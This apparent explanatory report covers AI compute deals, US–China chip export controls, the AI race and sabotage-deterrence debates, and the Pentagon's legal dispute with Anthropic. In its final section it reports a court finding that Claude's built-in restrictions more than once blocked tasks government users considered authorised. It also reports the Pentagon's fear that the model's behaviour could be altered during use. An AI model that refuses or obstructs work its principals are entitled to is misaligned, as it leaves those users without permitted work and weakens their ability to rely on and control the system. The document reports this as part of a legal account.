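OpenAI and Microsoft have both used their freedom to work with other companies. Amazon said in February that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic and Mistral, and in June it also released seven models of its own. But OpenAI is still a Microsoft customer. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, which 陆 estimates was about 70 per cent of its AI revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft earned another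 $10 billion from them in the next quarter, or 11 per cent of its total revenue.

### Anthropic's many suppliers

Anthropic has bought compute from almost every supplier. Its stock-market filing of 2 November 2026 listed $895.4 billion in commitments, and a new version eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. About $213.8 billion of the earlier total depends on conditions or comes with rights to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments. The figures of $517 billion and $518 billion that circulated in September were earlier, narrower counts.

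The deals below come from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Rijo, KSL, Kitson, Forlini, 2026) and *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026). The deals date from different months, so they do not add up to the total.

| Supplier | Reported value | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Equipment leases, largely impossible to cancel |
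| Google | $121.3 billion | Take-or-pay |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Runs to 2029; 90 days' notice cancels most of the part signed by September |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Take-or-pay |
| Nscale | $45 billion | Six years |
| Lambda | $35 billion | Six years |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Anthropic can cancel only if Microsoft breaks the contract |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | AMD also buys up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares |
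| Volta | $10 billion | Six years |

Anthropic is also starting to set up its own data centres through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the land and power, manage the buildings and lease the computers to Anthropic. Anthropic expects this to be cheaper in the long run and to make it less dependent on competitors.

### Why sell compute to a rival?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, all develop models that compete with Anthropic's. Yet Anthropic has promised these four companies at least $389.9 billion, according to Herrera and Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

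A hypothetical example shows why cloud companies sell compute to their rivals. Suppose Google could earn $4 billion in profit by renting Anthropic a block of compute, and Anthropic would use it to take $6 billion of profit from Gemini. If nobody else could supply the compute, Google should refuse, because renting it out would lose Google $2 billion overall. But if Amazon would supply it instead, Google would lose the $6 billion anyway, and refusing would mean giving up the $4 billion too. Amazon can reason in the same way. The cloud companies might be better off if they all refused, but none gains by refusing alone, and competition law generally forbids them to agree to refuse together.

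This reasoning assumes that the supplier has compute to spare. If Google's researchers are short of chips, every chip it rents out also slows Gemini. SpaceX probably had more chips than Grok's users needed, which would explain why it rents so many to a direct competitor.

Suppliers that own shares in a rival also profit from its success. Amazon reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income before tax in the second quarter of 2026, mainly from its stake in Anthropic. Most of this gain is unrealized, but it partly makes up for lost sales if Claude outsells Amazon's own models.

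Selling compute also gives suppliers leverage. In a shortage they can serve their own AI teams first, and they can learn something about a customer's plans from its orders, as Anthropic warns investors. Amazon has also offered Anthropic credit that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. This leverage does not depend on votes, since a supplier can do a developer more harm by delivering chips six months late than by voting against its directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of its non-voting shares are mainly business partners.

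Developers protect themselves by spreading their purchases across suppliers. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and uses its own software to decide which chips run each job. This lets it move work if one supplier raises prices or has too little capacity. The software took years to build, so a small developer would struggle to copy this strategy.

Anthropic is less independent than its list of suppliers suggests. Google guarantees Fluidstack's rent, and Nvidia is both an investor in Lambda and its landlord. A dispute with Google or Nvidia could therefore affect capacity that Anthropic buys from other companies.

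### Capital spending and debt

The largest technology companies are paying for much of the construction themselves. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). Together they plan to spend up to $740 billion. The four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Around two-thirds of Microsoft's spending is on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, which it will have to replace within years.

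AI companies and their suppliers increasingly borrow to pay for compute. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks to the global financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The biggest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made trouble in one place more likely to spread. The Anthropic deals could spread losses in several ways. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would owe money to Apollo's investors, Google might owe rent to TeraWulf's lenders, and Amazon would have to write down its shares while losing one of its largest customers.

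### What the competition authorities concluded

Competition authorities in Britain, the European Union and the United States have examined the best-known partnerships without blocking them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that it could not review Amazon's deal with Anthropic because Anthropic's British business was too small. It also found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to review. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, but it kept asking about the exclusivity terms.

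In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, deprive other start-ups of compute and talent, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their rivals. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

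Both European reviews were decided on influence or control over a company, which is what merger law covers. A supplier can have great power over a developer through compute contracts alone, and most of Anthropic's current contracts are newer than these reviews. But OpenAI has since negotiated its way out of most of the exclusivity that worried the authorities.

### How fixed payments make it costly to slow down

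Anthropic has promised its suppliers far more than its customers have promised Anthropic. Herrera and Kahn report that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and in June 2026 Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. In the 12 months after September 2026, $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion over those months, which is less than those commitments even before it pays staff and other expenses.

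Anthropic has $131 billion in hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it is not about to run out of money. But it can cover the later payments only by growing, as it tells investors: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

Fixed payments also make it more expensive to delay a model. Suppose a developer has quarterly revenue of $20 billion and spends $17 billion on compute and $2 billion on other costs, leaving a profit of $1 billion. Holding back a new model for extra safety tests would reduce both its revenue and its compute use by a tenth. If the developer pays only for the compute it uses, its compute bill falls by $1.7 billion, so the delay lowers its profit by $0.3 billion, to $0.7 billion. Under take-or-pay contracts it still owes the full $17 billion, so the delay lowers its profit by $2 billion, leaving a loss of $1 billion.

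This pressure has limits. While compute is scarce, a developer that delays training its next model can use the chips to serve customers with its existing models or for safety research. A developer also has some room to delay if it can cancel its contracts at 90 days' notice. In the example, the lost revenue comes from customers who switch to a faster competitor. If every developer delayed at once, fewer customers would leave, though revenue might still grow too slowly to cover payments that assume rapid growth.

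The alliances also give more companies a financial interest in AI developers moving quickly. Amazon's shares in Anthropic, Broadcom's promise to its lenders and Google's rent guarantees are all less risky if Anthropic keeps growing. A developer that wants to slow down may therefore face objections from the suppliers whose chips it needs for its next model.

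## How do governments compete over AI, and is it a race?

Governments compete over AI mainly by controlling who gets compute. The United States limits sales of AI chips to China. China subsidises its own chips and restricts exports of minerals that foreign factories need. Most other states offer money, land or political concessions in exchange for access to compute. This competition is a race in the strict sense only if the first country to build much more capable AI would gain an advantage that latecomers could not undo. Experts disagree about whether it would, and neither the United States nor China has consistently acted as if it would.

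### How the American controls work

An *export control* is a rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreigners. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these rules and decides on licence applications. For AI chips, it relies on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Since October 2023, any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for China, as have many weaker chips.

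TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so a rule that covered only goods leaving America would not apply to them. The *foreign direct product rule* therefore extends American law to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Since almost every advanced chip factory uses some American tools, the rule covers nearly all AI chips.

The controls also cover the machines that make chips, because a country that cannot buy chips will try to produce them. Only ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted some less advanced machines. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes AI chips for Huawei on older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese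 team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but that it had not yet produced a working chip.

### From the first controls to late 2026

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the first controls, in October 2022, targeted exports that "would advance China's military modernization and surveillance efforts". Nvidia responded by designing chips that stayed just within the limits. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023), a trade law firm, describes the October 2023 rules as closing such loopholes. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended the controls to more equipment and foreign-made products. The US has since both tightened and loosened its controls.

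| Date | American action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts chips that exceed limits on both performance and the speed of links between chips | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, which have slower links |
| October 2023 | Drops the test of link speed | Nvidia designs the much weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Adds fast memory and more chip-making equipment | Chinese companies rely on memory they had stockpiled |
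| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | The Trump administration says in May that it will not enforce the rule |
| April 2025 | Requires licences for the H20 | Washington allows sales again that summer for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| January 2026 | Considers licences for the H200 case by case | China blocks most imports |
| November 2026 | Restricts chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to obtain licences |

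The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20. Until January, BIS presumed it would refuse any application to sell the H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with individual review for chips with a TPP below 21,000. Sales to China must not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. A company's shipments of a given chip to China also may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the chips travel from Taiwan through the United States, where the government collects a 25 per cent import tariff.

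Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved licences to export more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*). Three people told The Information that the head of BIS had pressed staff to hurry (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

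Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, those in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, far more than the $2.4 billion Nvidia sold. Either Nvidia had not yet been paid for most of those chips or the count is too high.

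Beijing had therefore become a bigger obstacle to H200 sales than Washington. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News (*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026) that China would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones.

### China's replies

In 2024 China launched the third phase of its national fund for the domestic chip industry, with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. The subsidy makes up for Chinese chips needing more power for the same work. China can supply the extra power because it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

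But cheap power cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China, with up to 286 megawatts for AI computers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that the site has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

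China's best bargaining tool is its control of minerals. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets and chip-making machines, and nearly all of the world's gallium, which goes into some specialised chips. In 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium. In October 2025 it copied the logic of the foreign direct product rule, announcing that foreign companies would need Chinese licences even for some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths.

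Within weeks the two governments agreed a truce. China promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite for American users and their suppliers, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. In return, the United States suspended its new Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026, under BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). That rule, in force for only six weeks, had extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company they own at least half of. The threat over minerals brought about a concession that three years of complaints about chip controls had not.

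### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Some restricted chips reach China illegally. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. If a server with eight chips costs $300,000, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 85,000 chips. The difference is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port. Court cases are stronger evidence but cover less of the trade. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

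The largest suspected case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company. It reportedly made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia for AI chips, some of which may have gone to China, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, according to reports summarised in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). The department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November, after the affair became public and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned.

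Chinese companies could get compute more easily by renting it. Since 2023, a Chinese company has needed a licence to receive advanced chips even at a foreign subsidiary, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But it could rent the same chips in a Malaysian company's data centre and use them over the internet. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which are banned in China, and quotes a lawyer who thinks the training may have happened abroad.

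The November 2026 rule targets this practice. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP. That equals about 760 H200s, enough for a small business but far too few to train a frontier model. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by renting 700 chips at each of ten connected sites. The rule also drops a planned control on the weights of some AI models.

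Renting was probably a much larger source of compute than smuggling. The investment bank Jefferies expects the new rules to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion of data-centre revenue next year, Technopolis News reports. Even if only a quarter of that revenue came from Chinese customers, it would be several times the value of the suspected Malaysian smuggling over two years.

### Do the controls work?

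China has much less compute than the United States. It has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of their total performance, according to an Epoch AI analysis reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (Yam News, 2026). The average Chinese-owned chip is therefore little more than half as powerful as the world average. In the first half of 2026, 78 per cent of new AI compute went to the United States. China has only three of the world's 60 or so largest AI data centres, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

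Chinese officials often quote figures more favourable to China. Li (2026) reports in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering puts China's share of global computing capacity at 21 per cent and America's at 46 per cent, and expects China's to reach 30 per cent by 2030. But Wu's figures cover computing capacity in general, which is a weaker measure of the ability to train frontier models.

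The controls account for only part of the difference, because American companies also spend more. In 2025 Alibaba planned to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years, about a quarter of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 alone. Still, Chinese developers say that chips hold them back. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese outlet 暗涌 in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at under 20 per cent. Chinese companies have also bought smuggled chips and rented compute abroad, which suggests that these complaints are sincere,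 even if executives may prefer to blame chips rather than their own work.

The effect on the best models is harder to see. Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Dan Wang wrote in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* in November 2026 that the American lead was six to nine months. So the lag seems to have changed little.

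Other measures suggest that China has almost caught up. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap was 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, put it at 3 per cent in October. Such percentages shrink when tests become too easy. If an American model scores 97 out of 100 and a Chinese one 94, the gap is about 3 per cent, but the Chinese model makes twice as many mistakes, and on a harder test the two might score 40 and 20.

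Results also depend on which tests are chosen. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, but beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01. The measure in months is more informative, though it too covers only released models.

A steady gap of about seven months could mean that the controls have failed, since China keeps up with a fraction of the compute, or that they have worked, since China might otherwise have caught up. Renting chips and training on the outputs of American models have probably helped China. The controls have most likely had a greater effect on how many people Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run than on the quality of their best model.

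Future policy could greatly change the gap between American and Chinese compute. Rhodium Group compares a strict policy, which would stop smuggling, unlicensed renting and H200 sales, with a permissive one, which would let Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud providers. It estimates these ratios of American to Chinese compute in 2030.

| | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
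|---|---|---|
| **Strict controls** | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| **Permissive controls** | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

By 2030, strict controls would lead to the same 5 to 1 ratio if China's chip industry does well as permissive controls would if it does badly. Opponents of the controls, including Huang, say that strict controls speed up Chinese production by guaranteeing Huawei customers. If they are right, the fair comparison may be between these two cases, in which strict controls gain nothing. However, Beijing now limits H200 imports even when Washington allows them, so Huawei has protected customers under either policy. That weakens the case for selling more chips to keep China dependent.

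### What other states give up for access

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in changing its policies in exchange for chips. In 2024 its leading AI company, G42, agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese investments, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies will run much of the capacity. The Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. Six months later the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

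The Emirates get computing power that few other countries their size can match, but Washington can refuse the next licence. Data centres there are also exposed to attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may target data centres to harm their rivals. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain.

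Until recently, Malaysia benefited from doing business with both the United States and China. Its data centres bought American chips, and many rented them to Chinese companies. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many sales to American-owned companies. CyberScoop reports that the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted in these countries. A Malaysian operator may now have to give up its large Chinese customers to keep buying Nvidia's chips, while an American-owned competitor in Malaysia can import them more easily.

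The European Union wants compute that it controls. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced AI chips, and a €20 billion fund to help build them. European ownership would protect users if an American cloud company cut them off, but not if the US restricted chip exports, because the chips would probably come from Nvidia or AMD. The US AI Diffusion Rule would have limited chip sales to Poland and Portugal, both members of the EU and NATO. Europe could threaten to restrict exports of ASML's machines, which are needed to make the most advanced chips, but such a restriction would also hurt ASML and European chip buyers.

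Many American analysts want such countries to depend on American suppliers. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, wants the United States to export compute to other countries but not to China. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, think democracies have only a short time to pull ahead together. Under their proposal, partner countries would get chips sooner than by building their own industry, but would have to follow American policy towards China.

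### The case for calling it a race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that governments are in an AI race in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI to automate AI research, perhaps by the late 2020s, and to produce a decade of progress in a year or less. The result would be superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He thinks a lead of a year or two could then be as decisive in war as the US-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991.

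A small lead could become decisive even if the follower never fell further behind in time. Suppose China is seven months behind the United States and AI research becomes ten times faster in both countries. China still reaches each level of capability seven months later, but seven months now contain as much progress as nearly six years did before, so American systems are much further ahead at any given time.

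Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead is needed for safety. A country that is two years ahead can stop for six months when its systems become hard to control and still be ahead. A country with a two-month lead has to choose between stopping and staying ahead. This is a good argument for having a lead, but only if the leader uses some of that lead for safety, which it may not do if it fears losing its position.

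In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) attributes the American advantage to compute, where he puts the US lead at nine to one. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, and he estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. The gain in speed is smaller because many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. On this view, the United States could accept losing a few months because it could catch up again.

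### The case against

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that there is little evidence the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence. He thinks American companies and officials have used the idea of a race to argue against regulation, and that the idea could cause such a race.

China's policy documents mostly support him. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, a competitive goal. But its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is about adoption. It sets targets for the use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and has sections on industry, health care and public services. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this focus to both government policy and constraints on the industry. A shortage of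 chips makes cheap and useful models a sensible goal, so Chinese priorities might change if chips became plentiful.

Some Chinese companies do want superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named it as the company's goal in September 2025, and Liang has long said that DeepSeek is trying to build AGI. Published plans also cannot rule out a secret programme. China's handling of the H200s is better evidence, because it had to give something up. A government that expected the next two years to decide everything would hardly leave hundreds of thousands of powerful chips in Hong Kong to help its own manufacturers, although renting chips abroad reduced the loss. An American government that believed this would hardly have licensed the sale either. Until November, at least, both governments behaved as if they were in a long industrial contest.

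Talk of a race can still start one. Suppose a country loses 2 units, in money and accidents, if it sprints, and 6 if it holds back while its rival sprints. If it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is sprinting, its expected loss from holding back is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which is less than 2, so it holds back. If speeches in the rival's capital raise its estimate to 40 per cent, the expected loss rises to 2.4, so it sprints. The rival then sees it sprinting and has good reason to do the same. Unlike the companies in a prisoner's dilemma, both countries would have held back if they had trusted each other to do so.

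Arriving first also does not guarantee a lasting advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power for just four years, and could not use its monopoly to control the Soviet Union. AI may be even easier to copy, since a thief needs only a file. Parrack calls an American lead illusory if China can take the weights or the methods overnight. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread new technologies most widely through their economies, which were not always the ones that invented them.

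Much of the dispute therefore depends on how far AI can speed up its own development. Rhodium Group says Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls expect this to give the leader a decisive advantage soon, while Huang treated it as ordinary progress. Anthropic and Huang both had money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese models and Nvidia wants to sell chips to China. If slow experiments or limited compute hold back AI-driven research, the contest will look more like the one Ding describes. If they don't, a lead of a few months could matter enormously, but only to a country that can protect its models from theft.

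### Would states sabotage one another's AI projects?

A country that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive lead might try to stop the rival by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then still at Scale AI, proposes a strategy based on this threat. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under this strategy, a state would not try to gain dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin by spying, then hack training runs to corrupt them, then attack power supplies and finally bomb data centres. To keep this arrangement stable, the paper recommends that states make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and let others inspect some projects.

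Nuclear deterrence is an imperfect comparison because it threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when it is uncertain how close the rival is. Suppose country B would lose 100 if A won, thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A is about to win, and expects sabotage to work half the time. Sabotage reduces B's expected loss by 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5. If B expects to lose 10 from A's retaliation, it does nothing. If a mistaken intelligence report raises B's estimate to 40 per cent, the reduction rises to 20 and B attacks, although A has done nothing new.

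In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) doubts that states could judge a rival's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Satellites can find a data centre but not a better algorithm. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies and hackers to supply much of the missing information, which is plausible while frontier labs are poorly protected. But the United States needs better security to keep its lead, and that would also leave its rivals more uncertain and perhaps more inclined to strike early.

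David Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds in *Refining MAIM* that deterrence requires a clear line that rivals can see a project cross while they still have time to act. AI progress is gradual, and the last steps could be fast. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND worry that such threats could themselves cause a war.

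Sabotage might also achieve little. Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but copies of the weights may survive elsewhere, and a country with many data centres can continue the work at another. China has far fewer large sites than the United States and would find it harder to replace any it lost. The threat would therefore restrain China more than the United States, so Beijing has little reason to accept it as a basis for stability. Sabotage could plausibly delay a project by weeks or months, which would deter only a state that believed its lead was about that long.

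## Who decides how a finished model may be used?

A frontier developer usually holds its model's weights and writes the rules for customers, but governments can overrule it. In 2026 the US government forced Anthropic's two newest models off the market for 18 days. It also blacklisted the company for refusing to lift two limits on military use.

### Four kinds of control

Whoever holds a model's weights has the most direct control over its use. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests and cut off any user, but it loses that ability when it hands over a copy. The Pentagon, for example, runs its version of Claude on systems where Anthropic cannot see the requests, change the model or switch it off.

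The people who govern the company decide which models it trains and whom it serves. They can be replaced after the company has made its promises, so it matters who can dismiss them.

Terms of use are a contract in which the customer agrees not to use the model for certain purposes. If the developer cannot see what the customer does, it has to rely on the customer's honesty. A developer can also train a model to refuse some tasks, and the customer cannot easily undo that without the right and the skill to retrain it.

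A government may have legal power to block a model's release, which keeps the model from people who might misuse it. It may also have legal power to compel a company to supply the model to the government itself.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts what went wrong. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

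That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon demanded the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate AI. For instance, an agency may lawfully hold scattered records on millions of people, which its staff could never have read in full but AI can.

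On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If a competitor will do the work without a developer's limits, those limits provide little protection.

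Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts. The Pentagon argued that it could not trust a "black box" from a hostile supplier. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. He also complained that Anthropic had wanted the military to call for permission whenever it needed an exception, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation.

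Anthropic replied that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had it. The model does not change after delivery, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The government eventually retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude, and relied mainly on its distrust of the company.

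### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every point. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and she saw no sign that Anthropic would. The day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which would be unusual if he suspected the company of planning sabotage. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

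On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's support for regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, 2026, *Federal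 appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The rulings can both stand because they concern separate designations under separate laws, as the government stressed, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Lin was also considering Hegseth's much broader ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic.

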